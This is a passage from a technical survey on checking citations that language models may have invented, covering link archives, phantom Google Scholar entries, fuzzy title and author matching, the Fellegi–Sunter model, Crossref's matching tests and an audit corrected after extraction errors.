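Web pages have no registry. When a cited address fails, the page may have disappeared, or the model may have made up the address. The Wayback Machine, an archive of dated copies of websites, is the closest thing to a record of past pages.

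*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) used archived copies to tell stale web addresses from hallucinated ones. A program requested each address that a model had cited. If the request failed, the program looked for an archived copy, and classed the address as stale if it found one and as hallucinated if it didn't.

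They applied this to ten systems from 2024 and 2025, including two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of the links failed, depending on the system, and between 3.0% and 13.3% had no archived copy. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates of both. OpenAI's agent had a failure rate of 10.1%, but about two thirds of its failed links had once been real pages. Google's agent therefore has to stop inventing addresses, while OpenAI's needs a fresher search index.

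The true rates of invented links could be somewhat lower than the paper's published rates, particularly for sites that the archive visits rarely. This makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that its rates are conservative lower bounds. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented, as the researchers note in a footnote. This error makes the rates too high. The paper's main argument for calling them lower bounds is that it left out addresses where the website blocked the program. But when the researchers opened such pages in a real browser, 99.7% of them worked, so very few of the omitted links can be invented.

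The researchers also released a small tool, urlhealth, that labels links as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown. It uses "unknown" when a site blocks the request, times out or returns some other ambiguous response. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it labelled 10% to 20% of links unknown. Of 600 unknown links the researchers checked in a browser, 89% were live or merely blocked, so a checker that counted unknown links as broken would mostly be wrong about them.

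### When a fabrication gets into the index

*Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) describes a paper submitted in December 2025 to a journal that Ben Williamson edits. The paper cited a 2021 article by Williamson called "Education governance and datafication". Williamson had written about all three subjects but had not written that article. A web search turned up the same title with a different journal, the year 2022 and a coauthor, Nelli Piattoeva, but that article did not exist either.

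By the time Tay investigated, Google Scholar showed 43 citations to the nonexistent article. When Google Scholar finds a reference that it can't match to any document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". The entry has a title, authors and a citation count but no text, and a hurried researcher may take it for a paper that isn't online. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article and got a reply that it existed, along with a pointer to a web page that had cited it.

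The phantom reference may not have begun with a language model. Some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and people have long copied references without checking them. But Tay adds that these papers are poor-quality sources and their dates may be false.

Çıtak (2025) reports that Andrew Heiss of Georgia State University found dozens of published articles citing variations of non-existent studies. Zhao and colleagues found that entries known only from other papers' reference lists have become steadily more common in Google Scholar since 2024. Journals remove few of the fabricated references that create such entries. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the suspected fabrications remained in the published versions.

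The same audit shows how contamination can weaken a checker. As a last step, Zhao and colleagues looked up unmatched references in Google Scholar and accepted a title if several papers had cited it consistently. This protects real works that the other indexes lack, and Google Scholar does have wider coverage. *The Journal Coverage of Web of Science, Scopus and Dimensions* (2020) describes a small earlier study that found Crossref's coverage well below Google Scholar's. But the rule also accepts any fabrication that enough people have copied, probably including the phantom article.

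How quickly this gets worse depends partly on whether models keep inventing the same references. Dirk Spennemann examined 137 papers connected with the phantom reference and found duplication in nearly 30% of cases. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises the argument that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Spennemann also had AI write ten essays on datafication and school governance. He found that 9.2% of their references were fabricated, and one exactly matched the most common form of the phantom.

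Other evidence suggests that models rarely repeat a fabricated reference exactly. In the study of 26 models, the models had to supply the missing reference in 50 published passages that had originally contained a fabricated one. The new titles had little in common with the old ones (average similarity 0.34, where 1 is identical), and only 0.1% of the identifiers were the same. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), titles matched a real record 16.5% of the time when only one model produced them and 95.6% of the time when three or more did. If models often invented the same papers, agreement between them would be a much weaker sign that a paper exists.

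The results are compatible. Spennemann's essays were on the same subject as a phantom reference whose title consists of three common keywords and whose supposed authors are well known in the field. Most fabricated titles are longer and more specific, so a second model is unlikely to produce the same words. Parts of a reference may recur more often than the whole. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes two invented people, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, who appear in hundreds of AI-generated documents, sometimes as academic coauthors.

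A checker can avoid most of this by not treating a citation-only entry as evidence that a work exists. It shouldn't treat the entry as evidence of fabrication either, because Google Scholar creates the same kind of entry for print-only books and blog posts. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create entries from unmatched references, which makes them safer sources for an automatic check. These precautions help less with registries that anyone can add to, such as those for software packages, because someone can create a real package under an invented name.

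## Matching a reference to a record

Most programs take five steps to match a reference that has no usable identifier. They parse the reference into fields, normalise the fields, retrieve a few candidate records, score each candidate, and decide whether the best one is close enough to accept.

### From a reference to a few candidates

Suppose the program starts from the prose version of the earlier example, "Ertl and Rohde, The Molecule Cloud, J. Cheminform. 2012, 4:12". *Parsing* splits this string into authors, title, journal, year, volume and article number, which takes some guesswork because the string has no field names. Tkaczyk (2019), in *What if I told you that bibliographic references can be structured?*, gives the example of a reference to an article in *Science Fiction Studies*, where a program could assign the word "Science" to the title, the journal or an author's name. Some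 citation styles, including one common in chemistry, leave out the title.

Parsing errors carry over into every later step. In *Checking Citations Against Authoritative Sources in the AI Era*, Lechowicz describes a checker whose PDF parser is the part most likely to make large errors. Published parser scores may also be too optimistic. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Reference Extraction and Parsing* (2026), the usual test data are clean English reference lists, which differ a good deal from real documents in the humanities and social sciences.

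*Normalising* removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, punctuation and accents. It also expands known abbreviations, so the example becomes "the molecule cloud" in "journal of cheminformatics". Some differences are harder to remove. *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata* (Guenci, Heibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a matcher for OpenCitations, a non-profit database of citation links. The matcher handles different ways of writing Greek letters, but not titles or names in Chinese, Arabic or Cyrillic script.

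The program can't compare the reference with every record in a registry of 180 million, so it uses a search engine to find the most similar ones. The checker in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) sends the first author's surname and the title as free text and retrieves up to ten candidates. The query is deliberately loose because later scoring can't recover the right record if the search misses it, while a few irrelevant candidates do little harm.

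### How similar are two titles?

The usual measure is *edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

```
similarity(a, b) = 1 − distance(a, b) / max(length of a, length of b)

a = "the molecule cloud"     18 characters
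b = "the molecular cloud"    19 characters

change "e" to "a", insert "r":  distance = 2
similarity = 1 − 2/19 = 0.895
```

A checker with a threshold of 0.9, such as the one by Sakai and colleagues, would narrowly reject this pair, which is correct because a molecular cloud is a cloud of gas in space. But "90% similar" can mean different things in different programs. Another common formula counts a substitution as a deletion plus an insertion and divides by the combined length of the strings, which gives 1 − 3/37, or 0.919, so the pair would pass.

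The full title of Ertl and Rohde's paper has 74 characters after normalising. Writing "visualisation" with an "s" lowers the similarity only to 0.986. Leaving out the subtitle, as the prose reference does, lowers it to 0.24, although any reader would recognise the paper. To handle this, İlter also compared each title with the parts of the other title before and after a colon or question mark.

İlter used a title similarity threshold of 85% and also required every substantive word of five or more letters in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record's title. The extra rule is useful because even a 90% threshold allows seven edits in a 74-character title, enough to replace one short word with another and change the subject of the paper.

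### Choosing the threshold

A stricter matching threshold accepts fewer invented papers but misses more real ones. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) measured this on 115 citations written by language models, comparing titles only. The paper gives the error counts for the two lower thresholds. The other figures below follow from its percentages, which imply that 34 of the citations were real and 81 were hallucinated.

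| Title threshold | Hallucinated citations accepted, out of 81 | Real citations rejected, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 1 |
| 90% | 8 | 3 |
| 95% | 5 | 6 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% was worthwhile because it removed 16 false matches and added only two missed ones. Raising it to 95% removed three more false matches but added three missed ones, so overall accuracy stayed the same. The paper used 90%, which is reasonable for estimating how often a model hallucinates. A journal that wanted to avoid accusing honest authors might prefer 80% and have someone check the authors and year before accepting a match.

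The sample has only 34 real citations, so a single error changes the rejection rate by about three percentage points. Crossref suggests that fewer than 100 examples are probably too few to evaluate a matcher and that 1,000 to 2,000 are generally enough.

Crossref's *The myth of perfect metadata matching* warns against loosening the threshold each time someone complains about a missed paper, because a change that fixes one case can break many others that nobody has complained about yet. It is safer to rerun the whole test set after every change.

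### Combining the fields

Most matchers also compare the authors and year, but they combine the scores in different ways. The difference is largest for a reference with the right title and year and invented authors, a common kind of error in models' references:

| Source | Rule for accepting a record | Right title and year, invented authors |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Title similarity of at least 0.9 | Match |
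| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Up to 60 points for title, 20 for authors, 20 for year; 65 to 79 is a "probable" match | 80 points, just above "probable" |
| *sciwrite-lint* | Title, author, year and venue scores multiplied together, at least 0.70 | No match |
| *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) | Title at least 0.90, authors at least 0.50, same surname for first author | Not verified |

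In a weighted sum, a perfect title match can make up for a poor author match. Multiplying scores that each run from 0 to 1 prevents this, because a single score below 0.70 is enough to reject the match.

When a reference gives a real paper's title but invented authors, a program should use the title to decide which record the reference points to, then run a field check and report that the authors don't match. Accepting the record without comment would hide the invented authors, and rejecting it would suggest that the paper doesn't exist, although the program has found it. If the combined score is too low for a match, the program should at least keep the nearest record and show it to whoever reviews the flag.

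The paper on GPT-5.5 has an intermediate label, "possible paper", for candidates with a title similarity above 0.80 and an author similarity above 0.40. Its program checks the three best candidates, and a record found through a DOI still has to pass the title and author tests. If no candidate passes either set of thresholds, the reference is labeled "unresolved".

### The Fellegi–Sunter model

The points and thresholds in these rules are largely a matter of judgement. Fellegi and Sunter published a more principled way to set them in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). They worked at Canada's national statistics office and wanted to find records in two files that described the same person. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) calls their method the most widely used one for linking records.

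The method needs two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same thing. The second, *u*, is the chance that it agrees when they don't. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free record-linkage software, describes *m* as mostly a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. For example, two records of the same person might share a date of birth only 98% of the time because clerks make mistakes. Two records of different people might share a surname 0.5% of the time.

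Each field then gets a weight:

```
if the field agrees:      log2( m / u )
if the field disagrees:   log2( (1 − m) / (1 − u) )
```

A weight of +1 doubles the odds that the records match, and a weight of −1 halves them. The program adds the weights of all the fields to a starting value for the *prior*, the odds of a match before it has compared any fields. A missing field has a weight of zero, so a reference isn't penalised for lacking a year.

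The probabilities in this example for references are all invented. The prior is 1 in 100 million, the chance that a randomly picked record would have of being the right one in a registry of 100 million records that contained the cited paper once.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.95 | 0.000001 | +19.86 | −4.32 |
| First author | 0.97 | 0.002 | +8.92 | −5.06 |
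| Year | 0.90 | 0.05 | +4.17 | −3.25 |

```
prior:                        log2(1 / 100,000,000) = −26.58

all three fields agree:       −26.58 + 19.86 + 8.92 + 4.17 = +6.37
                              odds of about 83 to 1 for a match

first author disagrees:       −26.58 + 19.86 − 5.06 + 4.17 = −7.61
                              odds of about 1 to 195
```

A wrong first author can outweigh a matching title and year. With these figures, about five of the 100 million records would match the reference's title and year by coincidence but have a different first author. Only 2.6% of the time would the right record match the title and year but differ on the first author, so a coincidence is about 195 times as likely.

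Five coincidences may be realistic for a title like "Introduction", but not for "The Molecule Cloud - compact visualization of large collections of molecules". Fellegi and Sunter allow for this by giving each value its own *u*, so that agreement on a rare surname counts for more than agreement on a common one. If the chance of an accidental match on the long title is one in a billion instead of one in a million, the odds that a reference with the wrong author still points to the real paper change from 195 to 1 against to about 5 to 1 in favour. A simple similarity score treats the two titles alike.

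Fellegi and Sunter also allow for uncertain cases by using two thresholds. A pair that scores above the upper one is a link, a pair below the lower one is not, and a pair in between is a "possible link", which they assumed a person would have to examine at some expense. They proved that, for any error rates the user will accept, ranking pairs by the ratio of *m* to *u* leaves the fewest pairs between the thresholds.

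### Why the model is overconfident about inventions

The usual *u* applies to two unrelated records, but a fabricated reference is rarely unrelated to the record that the program compares it with. The model builds the reference from real topics, authors and journals, and the search engine then returns the real records most similar to it. A search for the phantom article "Education governance and datafication", supposedly by Ben Williamson, would probably return real papers by Williamson on the same subjects. In such cases the first author would agree almost every time, rather than the twice in 1,000 expected for unrelated records.

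The test with 115 citations gives a rough idea of the difference for titles. At the 90% threshold, 31 of the 34 real citations and eight of the 81 hallucinated ones matched a record's title. By this count, *m* is 0.91 and *u* is 0.10, so a matching title multiplies the odds of a genuine reference by about nine, compared with 950,000 in the invented example. The prior also changes, because the program is now judging the best candidate from a search and not a random record. The prior odds here were 34 to 81, and a title match raised them to 31 to 8, or about 4 to 1, which is far too low to treat the title alone as proof.

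Adding the author and year helps less than the model predicts, because the model assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently. Resnick (2017), in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, gives the example that two different people who share a first name are more likely than usual to share a surname, because both kinds of name vary with ethnicity. Similarly, an author often writes several papers on one subject, so a similar title and the same author tend to occur together, but the model counts them as two separate coincidences.

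One remedy is to estimate *u* from fabricated references and the best candidates a search finds for them. Fellegi and Sunter discussed a similar method, labelling a sample of pairs by hand and counting how often each field agrees, but doubted that it would be practical. This approach is probably easier for citations, since researchers can get a model to fabricate as many references as they need. But the estimate may not hold for a newer model if its fabrications are more convincing.

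### Crossref's tests

Crossref has published unusually detailed tests of reference matching. They are from 2018 and 2019, but they compare several methods on the same data and report both kinds of error. The first, in Crossref's *Matchmaker, matchmaker, make me a match*, compared four methods:

- Parsing, the method Crossref was using, splits the reference into fields and compares them with the records.
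- Search with a simple threshold sends the whole string to the search engine and accepts the top result if its relevance score is high enough.
- Search with an adjusted threshold first divides the relevance score by the length of the reference, because longer strings naturally score higher.
- Search with validation takes the results that pass the adjusted threshold and checks whether details such as the year, volume, pages and first author's surname occur in the reference. It then chooses the candidate that fits best, or none.

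The test data came from 2,500 randomly chosen Crossref records and 4,874 similar ones, added to make wrong matches more likely. A program formatted each of the 7,374 records as a reference in 11 styles, some with deliberate typos or scrambled titles, and removed any DOIs. The correct match for each reference was known because the program had generated it from a record.

A month later, Crossref's *Reference matching for real this time* repeated the comparison on 2,000 real reference strings that publishers had deposited without a DOI. These had missing spaces, leftover markup and sometimes two references run together. In the results below, precision is the share of the matcher's links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that it finds.

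| Method | Generated: precision | Generated: recall | Real: precision | Real: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 99.3% | 42.0% | 99.0% | 86.9% |
| Search, simple threshold | 98.9% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 81.9% |
| Search, adjusted threshold | 98.7% | 79.1% | 77.1% | 91.2% |
| Search with validation | 99.2% | 79.0% | 98.1% | 94.6% |

Validation hardly seemed necessary on the generated strings, but without it, almost a quarter of the links that search made on the real strings were wrong. The generated test had only two similar records for each sampled one, and every string had a matching record, so a matcher that always returned something was rarely wrong. Anyone who tests a citation checker only on references to real, indexed papers will likewise underestimate the need for validation.

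The higher recall on real references probably comes from the mix of styles. The generated test gave all 11 styles equal weight, and search did worst on those that leave out the title. References written by a language model almost always include a title, so 95% is probably a better estimate of recall for them than 79%.

Tkaczyk then tested 2,000 references that publishers had deposited as separate fields. Search with validation reached a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 95.0%, compared with 99.3% and 92.8% for Crossref's existing method. Separate fields allow a more exact comparison, but they were often incomplete. Among structured references without a DOI, 76% had no article title and 15% had fewer than four fields. The matcher still found a paper in *Epilepsia* that a rule requiring every field to agree exactly would have missed, because its first page was "S33" in the record and "533"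 in the reference.

### If every missed match were a fabrication

If a citation checker used a matcher with 79% recall and called every unmatched reference fabricated, it would wrongly flag 21 of every 100 real references, even if the registry listed them all. In a paper with 50 real references, it would wrongly flag about ten. İlter's audit found roughly one fabrication in every 700 references. At that rate, checking 1,000 references would produce around 210 false alarms, and one or two of the references would be fabricated.

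With the real strings, the matcher did better but the result for a checker would have been worse. Search with validation sorted the 2,000 references like this:

| Result | References |
|---|---|
| Linked to the right record | 1,129 |
| No link, and no record to find | 791 |
| No link, although there was a record | 58 |
| Linked to the wrong record | 7 |
| Linked to a record, although there was none to find | 15 |

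The matcher left 849 references, or 42% of the total, without a link. Crossref collected these references in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so practically none can be a chatbot's invention. The matcher missed an existing record for only 58 of the 849. Crossref had no record of the other 791, so adding registries might have prevented many more of these false alarms than improving the matcher.

The last row of the table shows the errors in these tests that are most like missed fabrications. The matcher wrongly linked 15 of the 806 references that had no record in Crossref (1.9%). In a few of these errors, it had found a related document, such as a book instead of one of its chapters. The rate is probably higher for fabricated references, because they resemble real papers more closely than references to unlisted theses or reports do.

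Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of fabricated references without deciding which ones were fabricated. They measured the share of references that went unmatched before language models came into use, and counted only the increase above that share afterward. Missed matches and gaps in the registries affect both periods, so they largely cancel out, as long as people haven't also started to cite more websites and other unlisted material. The method works for a large collection of papers, but an editor can't use it to check whether a particular reference is real.

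### Newer matchers

Crossref recommends search with validation for unstructured references, but its own reference matching still runs on the older system, according to Crossref's *Metadata matching*. In May 2026, Crossref (2026) announced that its records contained more than 2 billion citation links, about half of them from automatic matching. If the older method's 1% error rate in the 2018 test held for all the automatically matched links, around 10 million would be wrong. This estimate is rough because the test covered only one kind of reference.

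The first matcher in Crossref's replacement system links the names of research funders to the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list of universities, funders and similar bodies. Crossref's *Matching funders in scholarly metadata* describes steps much like those used to match references. The matcher retrieves 15 to 20 candidates, discards matches on very short or generic names such as "Department of Education", scores the rest and checks that the country is consistent. Without the country check, it would have made many false matches.

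Crossref tested the program on 3,505 hand-labelled names and reports 99% precision and 81% recall. These figures give common names more weight and count near answers, such as a parent organisation, as correct. When every name has equal weight and only the exact organisation is correct, precision falls to 94% and recall to 60%. The first pair of figures suits Crossref's aim of making as many correct links as possible. The second pair is more relevant to a program that looks for invented funders, because a common name, like that of a large national funder, is rarely in doubt. At 60% recall, a program that treated every unmatched name as invented would reject four in ten of the real ones.

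The results of the OpenCitations matcher by Guenci and colleagues depend heavily on how many points it gives each detail. It runs searches from strict to loose and stops at the first candidate that scores high enough. An exact title is worth 14 points, the author 7, the pages 8, the volume 3, the year 1 and the DOI 15. A match normally needs 26 points, but the program also accepts the best candidate if it scores at least 23. A reference that agrees perfectly on title, author and year scores only 22, so the program rejects it unless some other detail also agrees. This would most affect conference papers and books, which often have no volume number.

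That may partly explain the low recall, which was 58% on Crossref's data without DOI searches and 69% with them. On a carefully annotated set of references from 27 disciplines, recall was 76%, though the paper's text gives 79%. The reported precision was 100% throughout, but this is weak evidence that the matcher's links were correct. The evaluation counted a link as wrong only if it led to one of six listed DOIs, none of which were in OpenCitations. The matcher searches only OpenCitations, so it could hardly have returned any of them, and a link to an unrelated paper would usually not have counted at all.

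A language model can do the last step, deciding whether a candidate record is the cited work. *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) first looks for an exact match on title and first author. If that fails, it retrieves similar records and has a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compare the reference with each one. In a pilot with about 200 citations, exact lookup caught about 65% of the hallucinated ones, and approximate search raised this to about 75%. The paper reports a precision of about 80% for the full system. Precision and the share caught are different measures, so these results don't show how much the language model added. They are also based on only a few dozen hallucinated citations.

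A language model can recognise that a paper's subtitle has changed, or that two abbreviations stand for the same conference, without a separate rule for each. But it can choose only from the records the search returns, so if the right one is missing, using a better model for matching won't help.

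## How approximate matching goes wrong

Most matching errors occur because different works have similar titles, one work has several titles, names vary between lists, or a program garbled the reference while reading it from a PDF. Similar titles mostly cause false matches, while the other problems mostly cause missed matches, which a careless checker reports as fabrications.

### Different papers with similar titles

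"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. "Attention Is Not All You Need: Pure Attention Loses Rank Doubly Exponentially with Depth" (2021) is a different paper. If a reference to the 2021 paper leaves out the subtitle, its title differs from the 2017 title by only 4 characters in 29, so the two are 86% similar by edit distance. A program that accepts matches of 85% or more may link the reference to the 2017 paper. Raising the threshold to 90% prevents the wrong link but still doesn't find the 2021 paper, because the short title is only 33% similar to the full one.

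Approximate matching can confuse a paper with a reply to it, because the two often have similar titles. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that a model's attention weights, which show how strongly it weighs each part of its input, mostly don't explain its output. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) disputes this, and the two titles are 87.5% similar.

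Other similarity measures have the same trouble. RapidFuzz, a free library for comparing strings, offers several. Its "ratio" is the formula that counts a substitution as two edits. Its "token set ratio" compares the words in the two titles and gives 100% if one title contains every word of the other. These are the results, after removing capitals and punctuation:

| Titles compared | Same paper? | Edit distance | Ratio | Token set ratio |
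|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Attention is all you need" and "Attention is not all you need" | No | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| "Attention is not explanation" and "Attention is not not explanation" | No | 88% | 93% | 100% |
| "Attention is not all you need", without and with its subtitle | Yes | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| "The Molecule Cloud", without and with its subtitle | Yes | 24% | 39% | 100% |

Edit distance and the similarity ratio can both score the titles of two different papers as more alike than two versions of the same title. The token set ratio handles missing subtitles, but it can fail to distinguish a paper from its rebuttal.

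İlter's rule that every important word must have a counterpart doesn't help here, because it covers only words of five or more letters and "not" has three. The subtitle rule doesn't help either, because it compares part of a title only if that part contains at least three important words, and "Attention is not all you need" contains one. Read literally, İlter's rules would link the short title to the 2017 paper and reject the 2021 paper. "The Molecule Cloud" would fail too, since it has only two important words and a dash instead of the required colon or question mark.

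Fabricated titles can pass because of the same weakness. *CiteAudit* lists "keyword substitution" as a distinct kind of fabrication, in which a related but wrong technical term replaces the right one. İlter's word rule catches many of these substitutions because technical terms are usually long.

### One paper under different titles

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 conference paper that cites Kenny and Keane's "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". Searches in Google Scholar and DBLP returned nothing. After a long manual search, the researchers found the work under the title "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning", followed by a long subtitle. The citation had the right authors and conference, but it shortened the title and abbreviated its main terms. A program that compares characters would miss the match, though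 a person in the field would recognise it.

Sometimes the registry has the wrong title. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) traces one suspicious reference to a Semantic Scholar record that left out the last three words of "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural language generation tasks". The truncated title is 70% similar to the full one on arXiv, so a citation copied from Semantic Scholar would fail a check against arXiv at any usual threshold.

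Renamed preprints cause the same kind of mismatch. In İlter's second round of searching, 57 doubtful references had the same authors as a real paper but a different title, and 54 turned out to be real, so a different title under the same authors usually doesn't mean the reference is fabricated.

Translations are harder to match because the two titles may share no characters. Crossref gives the example of 聖マリア病院, Japanese for "St. Mary's Hospital". Translating the name would not identify the hospital, since hospitals in London, Manchester and elsewhere have that name. A program whose only title is a translation needs an identifier, or enough other details to find the record without the title.

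### Names that don't line up

Reference lists shorten, reorder and respell names. An initial can stand for several first names, and a surname from another alphabet can have several spellings, as with Chebyshev, Tchebychev and Tschebyscheff. "Et al." replaces some authors' names, so a program shouldn't count those authors as missing.

Registries also damage names. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a study of computing-education papers, found "C. I. Chesñevar" recorded in the ACM's data as "C. I. Ches nevar". A program that takes the last word as the surname would look for an author called "nevar". Other records had lost an "et al." that was in the published PDF.

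Writers also leave out authors. One reference in the same study credits a paper on brain imaging to Krueger, Santander, Weimer and Leach, but omits Huang and Liu from the middle of the list. All four cited authors are in the paper's record, so a program gives the reference 100% if it measures the share of cited authors found in the record, but 67% if it measures the share of the record's authors found in the reference.

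Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a checker that uses the more lenient of these measures. It searches Semantic Scholar and scores the best candidate out of 100. If it can't extract the authors or the journal from the reference, it uses the title score in their place:

```
score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

title 100, authors 33.3, journal not extracted (so 100):
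60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3     accepted, because the threshold is 80
```

The researchers tested the tool on the 100 fabricated NeurIPS references that *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* analysed, and it accepted six as verified. All six had titles at least 92.9% similar to a real paper's. Two had no extracted authors, so the tool used title similarity in place of the author comparison, which was the check most likely to expose the fabrication. Leaving out missing fields and rescaling the other weights would not have helped, because the lowest of the six scores would still have been just over 80.

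*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* reports that one of the 100 references gives the real title of a paper called MuSR but omits two of its authors, adds a researcher who did not write it and names the wrong conference. Three of the reference's four cited authors are correct, so it is probably the one among the six accepted references that had a perfect title score and an author score of 75. From the author list alone, it would be hard to distinguish from a reference with an ordinary slip, like the Krueger reference.

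### Damage before matching begins

PDF files store the position of text on a page, so a program has to work out where each reference starts and ends. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a widely used extraction program, often missed references when a list continued onto another page, and in some cases extracted only about 10 of 50. A checker that doesn't detect the missing references may report that a paper has no suspicious ones after examining only a fifth of the list.

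Extraction can also produce far too many flags. An early test of *sciwrite-lint* on 27 papers produced 1,334 warnings that a reference might not exist, about 49 per paper. Most came from PDF papers whose references had no DOI, so the program had to search by title. Some lookups failed without an error message, and some title searches returned the wrong paper. The developers then replaced the simple title search with the combined score described earlier.

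Results can also vary between runs when a language model splits references into fields. The model in Neralla and colleagues' tool may extract different fields from the same reference on two runs. The search may then return a different paper and the verdict may change, even though the scoring rules are fixed.

### İlter's re-audit

İlter's audit of 50 survey papers about language models shows how much extraction errors can distort a result. The first version labelled 939 of 5,514 citations as phantoms, the 17.0% mentioned earlier, but attributed 78.5% of them to parsing failures. A reader, Rafał Wrona, asked how the two percentages were related, which led İlter to re-examine the program and its data.

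One fault was in the pattern that searched for DOIs:

```
10\.\d{4,9}/[-._;()/:A-Za-z0-9]+
```

The pattern used to extract DOIs matches "10.", four to nine digits, a slash, and then as many letters, digits and listed punctuation marks as possible. It is *greedy*, meaning that it stops only at a character it doesn't allow. Where the space after a DOI was missing, the match included the text that followed, as in "10.1145/3544548.3581340.URLhttps://doi.org/...". The lookup then failed, and the program reported the identifier as hallucinated.

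Of the 154 citations with supposedly broken links, 116 had text attached in this way. Another 33 had identifiers that were cut short, such as "10.48550/ar", and the remaining five looked like complete arXiv DOIs.

The pattern allows the same characters as one that Crossref recommends. Crossref's *DOIs and matching regular expressions* (2015) reports that this recommended pattern matches 74.4 million of the 74.9 million DOIs Crossref had seen, but warns that a missing space can attach other text to a DOI. Such a pattern is good for checking whether a string could be a DOI, but much less reliable for finding where a DOI ends in damaged text.

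The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those papers contain 3,079 references, a third of the total, and nine of the 13 fabrications that İlter later found. The other four are in a paper from which the program did extract citations, but İlter could not trace any of those citations to them. The first version reported a fabrication problem, but as far as the data show, the program had not extracted any of the 13 fabricated references.

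İlter traced all 939 supposed phantoms:

| What the first version had labelled a phantom | Number |
|---|---|
| A reference that the new program confirmed | 652 |
| Text with no corresponding reference, such as part of a table | 208 |
| A real work with a wrong identifier, a web page or similar source, or a reference that could not be checked | 42 |
| A doubtful reference that manual review found not to be fabricated | 37 |

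For the second version, İlter used the papers' LaTeX files, which yielded 9,281 references from all 50 papers. A new pattern excluded spaces, commas, quotation marks and braces from DOIs. The program then removed any attached text beginning with "URL" or "http" and rejected obviously incomplete identifiers. It also compared titles only with titles, because comparing a whole citation with a record can produce a false match when the conference name in the citation resembles the title of the published proceedings.

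Even this program was poor at identifying fabrications. It confirmed 8,645 references and set aside 269 that were not scholarly works or could not be checked. It flagged 49 of the rest as likely fabrications, because it found no similar title or because the identifier belonged to another work, but only five of them were fabricated. The other eight fabrications were among 277 "partial matches" because their titles resembled those of real papers.

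### Why chimeric references are hard to catch

Nine of the 13 fabrications were chimeric references, including the Self-Refine example described earlier:

| Real work | What the reference keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Name, arXiv number | Authors, title |
| CodeMixBench | Name, arXiv number, both authors | Adds two coauthors; title, conference |
| REPE | Name of the method | Authors, title, conference, DOI |
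| ContrastiveMix | Name, conference | Authors, subject |
| A 2022 paper on moral biases in language models | First author, general subject, year | Title, journal, two coauthors' first names |
| MultiCoNER | Name | Adds coauthors; title, conference |
| A collection of Marathi text | Subject | Authors, title, conference |
| Scideator and Virtual Scientists (two references) | Names of the systems | Authors, such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa"; journal |

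The reference to REPE has a DOI with the correct prefix for the conference's publisher, so it looks right at a glance. The references to Self-Refine and CodeMixBench distort the works they cite, but their arXiv numbers lead to those works, so following the links seems to confirm the references.

İlter expected author names to reveal such references and added a second search round to compare them. The program took the surnames of the first three authors in the most similar record and looked for them in the reference. This identified only two of the nine chimeras. Five had titles so altered that the search no longer found the real work, so the program had no correct author list to compare. It classified the last two as real papers with changed titles because their authors seemed to match.

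The comparison checked whether the record's authors appeared in the reference, but not whether the reference listed anyone else, so adding two people to the CodeMixBench authors would not lower the score. It also ignored first names. The reference on moral biases had all the surnames right but changed Cigdem Turan to Ceyda Turan and Nico Andersen to Nora Andersen.

The chimeras don't prove that a language model wrote them, since an author working from memory or a faulty reference manager could make some of the same mistakes. But the two people added to the CodeMixBench reference reappear as coauthors of another paper that İlter could not trace, and another suspicious reference lists "The AI Guy" as its author. İlter thinks independent human slips are a less plausible explanation for such clusters. Eleven of the 13 fabrications came from two papers.

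The review has limits. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped prepare the verdicts, which İlter then reviewed. Only 46 of the 326 doubtful references were checked individually against publishers' pages and other sources. İlter judged the other 280 from the record already found, the reference itself and general bibliographic knowledge.

### The computing-education papers

Denny and colleagues had a copy of the metadata for the ACM's entire digital library, an unusually good source for checking references. They tried to match 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021 to the library's 723,930 publications. Their program used the DOI if there was one, then the title, and finally the longest run of important words that a reference shared with a publication's title. It linked 39,620 references. Most of the rest probably cited works from other publishers.

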